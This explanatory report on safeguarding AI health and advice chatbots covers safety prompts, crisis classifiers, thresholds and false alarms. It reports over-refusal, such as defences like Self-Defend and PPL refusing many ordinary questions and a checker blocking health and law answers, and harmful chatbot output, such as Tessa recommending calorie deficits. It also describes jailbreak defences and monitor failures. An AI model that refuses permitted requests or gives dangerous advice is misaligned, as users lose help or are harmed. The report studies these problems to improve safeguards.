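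A more basic problem with the crisis-resource check is that it would reject many good answers, because the rule is so literal. That also makes it easy to check. A reply that gives a different helpline fails, even if the number is correct for a user in Britain. Two of the five models that wrote the replies never used 988 or 911.

### Revising a rule for a money advisor

Suppose the maker of a money advisor wants a rule about retirement savings. The first version is sensible and easy to check:

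| Part | First version | Added after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user plans to withdraw or move retirement savings | Someone who contacted the user unexpectedly has told them to move money |
| Required action | Explain the tax, the penalties and whether the step is reversible; suggest a regulated adviser | First say that this looks like a scam; tell the user to stop and call the bank on the number printed on their card |
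| Forbidden action | Telling the user whether to go ahead | Explaining how to make the transfer |
| Exception | General questions about how pensions work | The ban on recommendations does not apply to a suspected scam |

A retired woman then writes that her bank's security team has just phoned to say that criminals are in her account and she must move her pension savings to a safe account within the hour. The advisor explains the tax, suggests she see a financial adviser and stays neutral on whether she should move the money. It has followed every part of the rule, and she may lose her savings. Read literally, Claude's rule on money, which favours facts over confident recommendations, has the same gap, although a well-trained model would probably warn her anyway.

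The new wording also needs testing on harmless cases. If any urgent request from another person triggered the warning, the advisor would warn a house buyer whose solicitor needs the deposit by Friday. If only unexpected contact triggered it, most buyers would not be warned. But criminals sometimes impersonate solicitors during a real purchase, so the maker might add a milder rule about confirming new bank details by phone.

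The maker should keep the pensioner's and the house buyer's messages as permanent tests, with variations on both, and run them after every edit. It should also write down the reason for the rule next to it. Otherwise someone shortening the prompt a year later may delete the line about scams because it looks redundant.

### The same model with and without its rules

Anthropic tested several models with and without the Claude.ai system prompt in September 2026, with its other production safeguards switched off. The largest gain reported here was 34 points, for Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Gains on other subjects were smaller, and one subject showed no gain.

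| Test | Fable 5.1 without | Fable 5.1 with | Opus 5 without | Opus 5 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests answered safely | 94.67% | 99.53% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.34% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Risky messages on disordered eating answered safely | 95.69% | 99.43% | 96.89% | 99.67% |
| Long conversations on child safety handled well | 84% | 100% | 86% | 99% |
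| Long conversations on elections handled well | 90% | 88% | 91% | 91% |

For Fable 5.1, the prompt cut unsafe answers to harmful single requests by about nine tenths, from 5.33 to 0.47 per cent. But with the prompt, the model also refused 0.34 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. If harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to one, the prompt causes more needless refusals than it prevents unsafe answers. It can still be worthwhile, because a needless refusal usually does much less harm than an unsafe answer about suicide or drugs.

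The election result suggests that a prompt helps mainly where its rules address the model's weaknesses. Opus 5's public prompt has detailed rules on child safety and distress, but its political rules mostly concern fair treatment of opposing views. The election test instead covers attempts to misuse the model, such as asking it to build a list of supporters with invented identities. The models also did fairly well on this test without a prompt, which left less room for improvement.

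These tests switch the whole prompt on or off, including its instructions on tone and length, so they can't show which rule changed the results. A maker can find out by removing one rule at a time and rerunning the tests. Scores from different reports are also hard to compare. Fable 5 with its prompt answered 98.51 per cent of harmful single requests safely in Anthropic's June report and 99.54 per cent in the September one. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates to its tests.

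### Why written rules bind only loosely

Subject experts can check written rules directly. A pharmacist can review Claude's instructions on children's medicines line by line, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Rules can also be tailored to one product. The medicine rule requires Claude to look up the label if web search is available, while a policy for every application couldn't rely on web search being available.

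But the rules can conflict. Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude shouldn't ask people to stay when they are ready to end a conversation. This is a good protection against chatbots that try to keep users talking. Suppose, though, that someone has talked about suicide for an hour and then writes, "I'm going now. Thanks for everything." Under the wellbeing rules, Claude should show concern, but under the rule on endings, it should let the person go. The prompt gives neither rule priority. The Raine family objects to the opposite instruction, that ChatGPT should not quit such conversations. A maker could resolve the conflict by adding an exception to the rule on endings for people who may be in danger.

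Rules also share the prompt with the company's other instructions. The Fable 5.1 prompt gained long passages on song lyrics and on drawing cartoon characters. Willison suspects that a lawsuit by music publishers led to the one on lyrics. No published test shows whether the extra text weakened the rules on distress. Anthropic also included a sample reply that turns down a request for a famous blue hedgehog and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Fable 5.1 the same request, it gave nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. A sample reply in a rule about suicide could similarly become a script, and a user in crisis who reads the same sentences every night may conclude that nobody is listening.

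Anthropic can attach reminders to a user's message in long conversations, but these are also only text for the model to interpret. If something must happen every time, such as a helpline appearing when a user states a clear intention to die, the maker has to put it in code.

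## Building a separate classifier in the application

The application's code can respond to danger in a message only if a classifier first detects it. The developer has to decide what text the classifier reads, what kind of program it is, where it runs, and what the application does if the classifier returns no score.

### What the classifier reads

An input classifier checks the user's message. It is useful for risks that come from the user's situation, because someone who writes "I can't do this any more" may need a helpline whatever the model answers. An output classifier checks the model's draft for risks the model introduces, such as a calorie target for a person with an eating disorder.

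Some dangerous answers can be recognized only alongside the question. "Yes, you can stop whenever you like" is a good answer about an evening class but a dangerous one about heart medicine. A whole-exchange classifier evaluates the question and answer together, and may also evaluate the rest of the conversation.

General-purpose products and services differ in what they check. OpenAI blocks unsafe ChatGPT answers more strictly for minors and for people who haven't logged in, and it blocks images of self-harm for everyone. Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft cloud service through which other companies use OpenAI's models, runs both the user's prompt and the finished answer through a group of classification models, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier that outside developers can add to their own products, labels both user messages and assistant replies within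 a conversation, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026).

Blocking a message based only on an input classifier is risky. In *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, a developer describes an assistant that could answer "Are vaccines safe?" but not "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" The filter rejected the second question before the model could respond. People who have heard the myth need the correction most, but an input classifier runs too early to check whether the model would have given it. It is usually better to use an input classifier to add something, such as a banner, and to block only with a classifier that checks the answer.

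Reading the whole conversation gives a classifier more context but takes more computation. A classifier that rereads everything each time the user writes will have processed 5,050 user messages by the hundredth, counting repeats, compared with 100 for one that reads each message once. Reading only the last few messages and carrying forward a running risk score takes less computation than rereading everything, but loses the details behind the score.

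### Four kinds of classifier

| Kind | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Looks for listed words and phrases | Misses any wording that isn't on the list |
| Embedding model | Compares the message's meaning with that of known examples | Can confuse past danger with present danger |
| Small trained model | Applies patterns learned from labelled messages | Unreliable on language unlike its examples |
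| Language model with a written policy | Reads the policy and the text, then gives a verdict | Slow, and can misapply the policy |

An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "I want to disappear for good" and "I don't want to exist" have similar embeddings although they share few words, whereas a keyword list would need to include both phrases to catch them.

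A language model with a written policy is the easiest kind of classifier to change, because an editor can add a category without collecting thousands of new examples. But relying on the policy text alone is risky, because a language model can misapply even a simple rule, as one did with a rule about crisis numbers in the test at the University of California, Irvine. Many makers therefore use a language model trained further for this one task. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, calls such a classifier a guardrail model. Llama Guard was an early example, with six risk categories that developers could adapt to new policies, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026).

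Much simpler programs can work well in the right place. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, built one for Cerebral, an American telehealth company whose patients send chat messages to their clinicians. Crisis messages could wait in the same queue as requests to move an appointment. The system looked for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and threats to kill, in two steps:

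1. A filter discarded every message that contained none of 275 listed words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts".
2. Logistic regression, a statistical formula that gives each phrase a weight and adds the weights up, estimated the probability that a remaining message described a crisis.

Crisis messages to train the classifier on were hard to find. The team labelled 596 messages that had passed the filter, and only 17 of them were crises. It then used Cerebral's record of patients in crisis and labelled messages those patients had sent during the week before. Of these 606 messages, 365 were crises.

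In October 2022 Cerebral ran the system on all 102,471 messages patients sent. The filter passed 9,795 of them to the formula. Overall sensitivity was 0.98 and precision was 0.66, which works out at roughly 820 flags in the month, about 280 of them false alarms. Crisis specialists reviewed every flag, typically within about ten minutes of the patient sending the message, compared with an average wait of more than nine hours before the system.

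The sensitivity figure is uncertain because nobody read all the messages that the system left unflagged, so a miss counted only if a staff member noticed and reported it. The article also gives two different counts of the crises that the keyword filter discarded, 4 and 28. On the higher count, the filter alone missed 5 per cent of crises. The missed phrases included "tired of being alive" and "not exist".

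The false-alarm figure may not carry over to a consumer advisor either. In an earlier test, on messages the team had collected in the same way as the training set, the system left only 12 per cent of the harmless messages unflagged. Many of these came from people who were about to have a crisis, and they resembled crisis messages far more than "Thanks for helping me meet with someone" does. A mental-health app gets many harmless messages that are this hard to tell from crisis messages.

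Invented conversations can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports results on a scale where 1.0 means the classifier scores every risky conversation above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On machine-written conversations, Llama Guard 3 and its rival Qwen3Guard both scored close to 1.0, so a maker could not have used that test to choose between them. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695.

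### Where it runs and what happens when it is late

Most classifiers run on a server that belongs to the app's maker or to a cloud company. A maker that uses its own server decides when the classifier changes. If a cloud company updates its filter, the maker has to retest the safeguard even though it changed nothing itself. A classifier on the user's phone would keep the score private, but it would have to be small, and users who never update the app would keep the old version.

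An input classifier can run while the model is writing, so it adds no delay unless it is slower than the model. An output classifier has to wait for the text. Many chat products stream their answers, displaying the first words while the model is still producing the rest, so by the time a finished answer can be checked, the user has already seen it. The maker can hold the whole answer back until it has been checked, or check it in pieces and stop when a piece fails. Stopping partway leaves the user with the beginning of an answer that was flagged as unsafe.

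Sometimes the classifier fails to return a score because its server is overloaded or the connection drops. An engineer therefore sets a time limit, perhaps one second, and decides what the application does if no score arrives by then. The application can fail open, which means carrying on as if the text were safe, or fail closed, which means withholding the answer.

Neither failing open nor failing closed is right for every product. A chatbot that explains planning permission can fail closed with little inconvenience, since the user can try again or look the rule up. A person who has just disclosed a suicidal thought and gets an error message may not try again. If the check on the user's message fails, a reasonable default is to show the model's answer with the banner, because an unneeded banner does little harm. If the check on the draft fails, the code can retry it once and, if that fails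 too, show a prepared message that includes a helpline.

A missing score needs its own label in the code. If the software records it as zero, a failed check looks the same as a safe message. Long conversations are the most likely to exceed the time limit because they take longer to process, and the model itself is also weakest in them. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of risky conversations when it runs, but 10 per cent of its checks on long conversations time out. If one check decides each conversation and the code treats time-outs as safe, the classifier catches only 85.5 per cent of risky long conversations. Tests of a classifier should therefore count time-outs as misses wherever the application treats them as safe.

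### Ash's two-stage classifier

Classifiers trade off accuracy against speed, so Ash's makers use two in sequence. The company tuned the first, an embedding-based model, to catch nearly everything that might indicate suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A slower language model then examines only what the first flagged and tries to remove the false alarms. If the second model confirms the risk, the code displays the safety banner and starts the period of closer monitoring.

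Some invented numbers show the benefit. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are risky:

| | Risky messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the embedding model | 98 | 1,500 | 6% |
| After the language model | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The language model processes only 1,598 messages, about a sixth of the total, and most users with nothing wrong never see a banner. But the second stage can only remove flags, so even a more capable language model could not recover the two risky messages that the first stage missed. A maker should therefore put most of its effort into finding the first stage's misses. Slingshot trained the system on real use of the product instead of examples its developers had made up, which should help catch such messages.

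According to Stamatis and colleagues, the classifier reads only the user's text, not the chat model's output. An agreeable model might answer a worrying message cheerfully, and a classifier that read the answer could rate the exchange as less serious than it was. The separation also lets Slingshot replace the chat model without changing what the classifier receives.

Because the classifier is separate from Ash, the two can respond differently to the same message. If a user mentions a suicide attempt from years ago, Ash can keep talking about it without switching to a crisis script, and the classifier can still trigger the banner.

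A classifier that reads only the user's messages can lack context. If Ash asks, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" and the user writes, "Yes, most nights", the reply is hard to interpret without the question. A maker could avoid this by also giving the classifier the model's last question, but not the rest of its answer. This design also does nothing about a harmful answer to a harmless-looking message, because closer monitoring of Ash's answers starts only after the classifier has confirmed a risk.

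In one real conversation, a user described a private code in which shapes stood for things like self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the risk, but the chat model recognised the symbols and gave crisis resources. Clinicians who audited 20,000 Ash conversations confirmed 80 risky ones that the classifier had missed.

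### Detection by conversation and by turn

A newer design gives the classifier the whole conversation and uses the result to change the model's answer. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested it in a study from Sword Health, a digital health company. It has three parts:

1. A small language model reads each new user message with everything before it, and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others.
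2. A larger model, GPT-5-chat, checks each flag against a written policy. It rejects figures of speech, academic discussion and past events with no sign of current risk.
3. If the larger model confirms the flag, the code adds instructions to the text that the chat model reads. They cover acknowledging what the person has said, clarifying an ambiguous remark and suggesting suitable help.

The researchers had a language model play patients, based on 200 profiles drawn from real mental-health posts. Five licensed psychologists then marked the turns where they saw a risk that called for action. Across 400 conversations, the system detected self-harm with a sensitivity of 0.91 and any risk with 0.92. When the researchers scored individual turns, the sensitivity for any risk fell to 0.57.

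Much of the gap comes from whether detection is counted by conversation or by turn. Suppose psychologists mark the last eight turns of a conversation as risky, and the system misses the first two, flags the next four and misses the last two. The conversation counts as detected, but the system has caught only half of the risky turns.

The psychologists' labels account for some of those missed turns. A turn counted as risky if even one psychologist marked it, so the system was judged against the most cautious one. When at least two psychologists saw a risk in the same conversation, they agreed on the turn where it began in 61 per cent of cases and were more than one turn apart in a quarter.

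Some of the delay was real, however. This is when the system first flagged the 264 risky conversations, compared with the psychologists:

| First flag | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 |
| Same turn | 146 |
| One turn later | 37 |
| Two or more turns later | 55 |
| Apparently never | 21 |

In about a fifth of the risky conversations, the user got at least two ordinary answers after a psychologist would have been concerned. Later misses matter less because the system keeps the instructions in place over the following turns once it has confirmed a risk. The delay before the first flag is probably the most useful number for a maker to track, but neither sensitivity figure measures it.

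The instructions had a large effect. For each conversation, Areias and colleagues produced two versions that were identical up to the first confirmed flag, then continued one with the instructions and one without. With the instructions, the estimated chance that a psychologist would judge the response to the risk appropriate rose from 28.3 to 87.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download, and from 62.9 to 88.5 per cent for GPT-5-chat. They found no clear sign that either model became more likely to overreact.

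That last result covers only conversations with a real risk. The system also flagged about 15 per cent of the safe ones, and nobody rated how the model then treated those users. The researchers did not measure the delay either, although a flagged message has to pass through two models before the chat model can begin. When GPT-5-chat was the chat model, it also checked the flags, so a misunderstanding could affect both the check and the answer. In Ash's design, the chat model does not influence detection, but the banner does not change the answer. A product could use both a banner that depends on the classifier alone and instructions that improve the answer when the model follows them.

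### The Tessa chatbot

In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website. It was a scripted programme on body image and eating disorders that ran alongside a helpline with human staff. On 31 March 2023 NEDA told the staff, who had just formed a union, that the helpline would close and that Tessa would take over around 1 June. On 29 May the activist Sharon Maxwell published evidence that Tessa had recommended calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA suspended Tessa the next day.

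In *Preventing Another Tessa*, Reddy and Reddy (2025) describe Tessa as a scripted bot without generative AI, but report that NEDA blamed "non-programmed responses". A script can only give answers that someone put into it, so somebody had presumably changed the content or the software. Reddy and Reddy suspect that changes, including updates from the supplier, went live without proper review. No separate check screened Tessa's answers before users saw them.

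One paper proposes middleware, software that sits between the user and the chatbot, and compares six designs. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 harmful requests for diet advice and 50 safe ones, and a small model, Gemma 2 2B, answered them. The time and amount of text for each design are given as multiples of the first design's.

| Design | Harmful requests blocked | Time | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 2 of 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
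| Strict system prompt | 11 of 50 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Keyword filter on the request | 26 of 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model check on the request | 47 or 50 of 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Model check on the draft | 50 of 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in one step | 50 of 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

For the check on the request, the article's text gives 47 and its table gives 50.

Reddy and Reddy prefer the last design. The model writes its answer, then adds a verdict in a fixed format on whether the answer is safe. The code reads the verdict first and discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable. They also recommend that the code search approved answers for calorie figures and banned phrases.

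The test doesn't support the researchers' claim that this design is as safe as several separate checks. A filter that blocked everything would also score 50 out of 50, and the researchers counted how many safe requests each design blocked but did not publish the numbers. A perfect score on 50 requests is also compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 6 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the requests were mostly clear-cut.

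The bigger weakness is that one model both writes the answer and checks it. If the model wrongly classes a calorie target as good advice, it will give the target and then approve it. The separate checks in the experiment used the same small model, so they partly share this weakness. Reddy and Reddy recommend using a different model for the check, but they reused Gemma because they had limited computing power and wanted the test to be repeatable.

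The plain search for calorie figures is the most convincing part of the proposal, although the experiment did not measure how much it adds to a model's classification. The search would probably have stopped the answers that Maxwell published, and if NEDA had run it in its own code, an update by the supplier could not have removed it. It suits a chatbot with one narrow purpose, but a general health advisor would need a more selective check, since athletes and people with diabetes have good reasons to ask about calories.

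### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services, shows the same choices outside health. The Government Digital Service, which runs the government's website, launched it in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, as its post *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced. The chatbot draws only on published government guidance. Its official record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, and the developers' notes in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describe these checks:

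1. Code searches the question for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one.
2. Before the main model drafts an answer, separate requests to a language model test whether the user is trying to get around the rules and sort the question by type, such as a greeting or a request for advice.
3. After the draft, another request checks it against a numbered list of forbidden content, including personal data and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any rules it breaks.
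4. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

The output check dates from 2024, when testers provoked bad answers that the team didn't think it could prevent by rewriting the system prompt. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), the team considered a separate request for each rule, one request covering all the rules, and a specially trained model. Separate requests would have been easier to understand and adjust but slower and more expensive. The team chose the single request, partly to meet a deadline, and accepted the risk that a long, complicated instruction would cause mistakes. It also noted that it would need to monitor false alarms. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) states that the guardrails significantly reduce risk, but gives no figure.

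In the October 2025 record, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the questions, wrote the answers and checked them, so the search for card numbers was the only check that didn't depend on that model's judgement. It is also the crudest check and can't recognise a name or a medical history.

Checking finished answers makes the service slower. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that users waited an average of 10.7 seconds, mainly because the team chose accuracy over speed. Users liked a streamed version, but the team would have to redesign some of the guardrails to offer it. A ten-second wait is tolerable for a question about tax, but someone in distress may take the delay as a refusal to answer.

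These checks also catch only what is on their list. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a test in which The Times asked a chatbot what would happen to a person's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the person would remain eligible. Eligibility depends on expected adjusted net income, which can differ from salary, so the chatbot should have asked for more information. The reply was polite and contained no personal data or politics, so checks for those things would not have caught the error. The application would need another classifier that compares each claim in the draft with its source guidance and looks for missing conditions.

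## Setting the classifier's threshold and limiting false alarms

A classifier with a lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are fine. In a general-purpose product, these false alarms increase much faster than correct detections because very few messages come from people in danger.

### How rare risky messages are

OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025:

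| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the October 2025 share of users still held, about 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

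Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) nor its May post on safety summaries gave new estimates. In October, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026). The company plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

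OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot. One reason is that any system for finding these conversations makes mistakes. Suppose 500 of a million messages are risky, and a detector catches 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless messages. It would flag about 1,450 messages, nearly three times the number that are actually risky. OpenAI's post doesn't explain how the company corrected for such errors, so the estimates are rough.

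### Why most flags are false alarms

Take the same million messages, 500 of them risky. A classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity sounds good, and it does catch 450 of the risky messages. But it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,500 harmless ones, which is 9,995. Its precision is about 4 per cent, or 22 false alarms for every correct flag. The general formula, where prevalence is the share of messages that are risky, is:

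precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Raising sensitivity hardly improves precision. Even a classifier that caught all 500 risky messages would have a precision of only 5 per cent. But raising specificity from 99 to 99.9 per cent lifts precision to 31 per cent.

Another way to raise precision is to run a second check on the flagged messages only, as Ash does. Suppose this check has 95 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity:

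| | Risky messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Total sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 450 | 9,995 | 4% | 90% |
| After both checks | 428 | 200 | 68% | 85.5% |

The second check removes 98 per cent of the false alarms and loses 22 more people who needed help.

These figures understate false alarms because they assume that the two checks make errors independently. Harmless messages that one classifier wrongly flags tend to look like crises, such as song lyrics or a memory of a bad year, and another classifier may well flag them too. If the second check cleared only 80 per cent of them, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be 18 per cent. The figures may also understate sensitivity, since the risky messages that the first check flags are often plainly worded, and the second check is less likely to miss those.

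Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) calculated the precision of three classifiers in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. Most of the team worked for Verily, a health-technology company that had built one of the classifiers to detect mental-health crises. The other two were general moderation tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The team ran one test on 1,800 messages written by language models and another on 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset. Half the messages in each test involved a crisis.

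| Classifier and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision if 0.5% of messages are crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily, own messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 38% |
| OpenAI, Verily's messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 68% |
| NVIDIA, Verily's messages | 75.9% | 75.6% | 1.5% |
| Verily, NVIDIA's messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI, NVIDIA's messages | 88.2% | 89.9% | 4.2% |
| NVIDIA, own messages | 90.7% | 88.6% | 3.8% |

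In the Verily filter's own test, 99 per cent of its flags were correct, because half of the messages were crises. The researchers projected that this would fall to 38 per cent in a service where one message in 200 is a crisis. At one in 2,000, the rate OpenAI estimated for suicide risk, about 6 per cent of the filter's flags would be correct.

The filter's specificity fell sharply on NVIDIA's messages. Verily's harmless messages were about topics like appointments and insurance, which few classifiers would mistake for a crisis. NVIDIA's came from a category on suicide and self-harm, so they were probably much closer to real crisis messages. A maker should test specificity on messages from its own product, because a test on easy messages can understate the false alarm rate by a factor of ten or more.

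Testing should also cover many harmless messages. The 68 per cent precision projected for OpenAI's tool depends on a single false alarm among 900 harmless messages, and the researchers' margin of error runs from 30 to 95 per cent. Even a classifier with no false alarms in 900 harmless messages could still raise them at a rate of one in 300 over the long run, which would reduce the precision in the million-message example to 12 per cent.

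Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms rule out fully automatic use unless the burden on users who are not in crisis is acceptable, and they want people to check the alerts. Human review is sensible before a phone call to someone's mother, but it seems too strict a requirement for showing a small banner with a helpline number.

### A threshold for each action

The application can compare one score with several thresholds, each tied to a different action. If an action does B amount of good in a real case and C amount of harm in a false alarm, the application should take it when the probability of danger is above C / (B + C).

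Suppose a clinician judges that one needed banner is worth 200 needless ones. The break-even probability is then 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. Contacting a relative about someone who is fine does far more damage. If one needed call is worth only four needless ones, the break-even point is 20 per cent. Here is how the classifier from the million-message example might perform at four thresholds, with invented numbers:

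| Threshold | Risky messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Risky share of the messages this step adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 50 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 350 | 1,000 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 450 | 9,995 | 4% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 480 | 30,000 | 1.6% | 0.15% |

The last column shows how far to lower the threshold. On these judgements, the threshold for the banner should be 0.60, because messages scoring between 0.60 and 0.80 are risky 1.1 per cent of the time, which is above the 0.5 per cent minimum. Lowering it to 0.40 would reach 30 more people but show about 20,000 more needless banners. Overall precision at 0.40 is still 1.6 per cent only because that average includes the more accurate flags at higher scores. The threshold for calling a relative should be 0.95.

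A classifier's score is usually not the probability that a message is risky. In the table, a message that scores 0.70 has roughly a one in 90 chance of being risky. This is partly because developers often train classifiers on sets where half the examples are risky. If a score of 0.90 is accurate in such a set, it corresponds to a probability of about 0.45 per cent when only one message in 2,000 is risky. The maker therefore has to label a sample of real messages at each score level before it can apply the formula.

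Wrongly blocking an answer does more harm than showing an unneeded banner, because it leaves someone without the help they asked for, but less harm than making an unneeded phone call. The threshold for blocking should therefore be higher than the one for a banner and lower than the one for a call. It should apply to the classifier's score for the draft answer rather than its score for the user's message.

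At 0.95 the classifier misses 300 of the 500 risky messages, which is a lot for the most serious action. Human review allows a lower threshold. The code could send everything above 0.80 to trained staff, who would contact a relative only about cases they confirmed. Reviewing those 1,350 flags would take 45 hours at two minutes each. Reviewing everything above 0.60 would take about 350 hours for a million messages, and ChatGPT handles far more than that. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. If a threshold flags more messages than reviewers can read the same day, the people whose messages are read last may get help too late.

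OpenAI reserves its more serious actions for cases that people have reviewed. In May 2026 it began letting adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify about a serious self-harm concern, and OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) describes both automated detection and trained reviewers. Its threshold for calling the police is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that quarter's total of more than 200 police referrals. Without knowing how many cases were reviewed or how many referrals were mistaken, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

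A classifier with a high threshold will also miss some real cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of such conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that psychiatrists had judged 251 of the 450 test prompts to warrant a crisis resource. OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that much of the testing came before its family controls had fully launched and that linking two accounts securely can take hours. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

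Two alerts from 251 prompts doesn't mean that the system caught under 1 per cent of the cases that warranted an alert, because a message can warrant a helpline without warranting an alert to a parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history. If so, this may be a deliberate way to avoid false alarms, but it would fail a teenager whose first disclosure is urgent. The institute also found that, after the launch of the teen version, ChatGPT left out more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. Fear of false alarms can't justify missing that many, because mentioning a helpline unnecessarily does very little harm.

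Lowering a classifier's threshold catches only the misses that scored close to it. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it was tuning its thresholds because its classifiers had underestimated the severity of some content. Such tuning can catch a message that scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.60, but not one that scores close to zero, as the last photograph in the Raine case allegedly did. A maker should first check the scores of its known misses. If most are far below the threshold, the classifier needs retraining or more context.

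### How false alarms add up across layers

In the two-check example both checks had to agree before anything happened, so false alarms fell and misses rose. Safeguards that can each stop an answer on their own have the opposite effect. A harmless question then gets its answer only if every safeguard lets it through. When false alarms are independent, the share of harmless questions that fail is:

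1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

where each f is one safeguard's false-alarm rate. Fable 5.1, with its system prompt, refused 0.34 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Put a classifier with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on each side of it, and 2.3 per cent of those requests would fail, nearly seven times as many. If the safeguards tend to stop the same harmless questions, the total is lower. Overlapping errors are bad for catching danger but limit the damage to ordinary users.

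Some safeguards also make the surviving answers worse. In July 2026 Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured the side effects of 11 defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. They used six small open models from 2024 and checked how often each defence let unsafe requests through and how often it turned down safe ones. On three of the models they also measured accuracy in school mathematics, following instructions, and multiple-choice questions on health, law and mathematics. These are some of the results for one model, Mistral 7B:

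| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary questions refused outright | Health questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% | 42% |
| Self-Defend: the model examines the request first | 1% | 68% | 10% |
| PPL: a filter rejects improbable wording | 27.5% | 43% | 42% |
| Llama Guard: a separate model checks the answer | 25.5% | 2% | 14% |
| Self-Exam: the model checks its own answer | 26% | 3.5% | 42% |

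Self-Defend was by far the best at stopping unsafe requests but made the model nearly useless. PPL refused 43 to 45 per cent of ordinary questions on all six models and stopped almost nothing unsafe. Zhang and colleagues still recommend PPL, calling it often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because it barely changed accuracy or running costs. That recommendation is hard to accept for a product, given how many ordinary questions PPL refused.

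Llama Guard's results are the main concern for a consumer advisor. It did not change mathematics scores, but on all three models it cut accuracy to 14 or 15 per cent on health questions and 9 or 10 per cent on law questions, roughly what guessing among ten options would give. The checker probably treated medical and legal answers as unsafe and blocked them. Refusals of ordinary questions barely rose on Mistral, so a maker who tested only general chat would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of output check for consumer applications, but their own figures contradict that suggestion for an advisor on health or law.

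One defence, which rewords the user's request before the model answers it, led five of the six models to accept a larger share of unsafe requests. On Llama 3.1, the share rose from 7.5 to 31.5 per cent. Another defence, which generates several answers and compares them, increased delay and energy use by more than 400 per cent on the same model.

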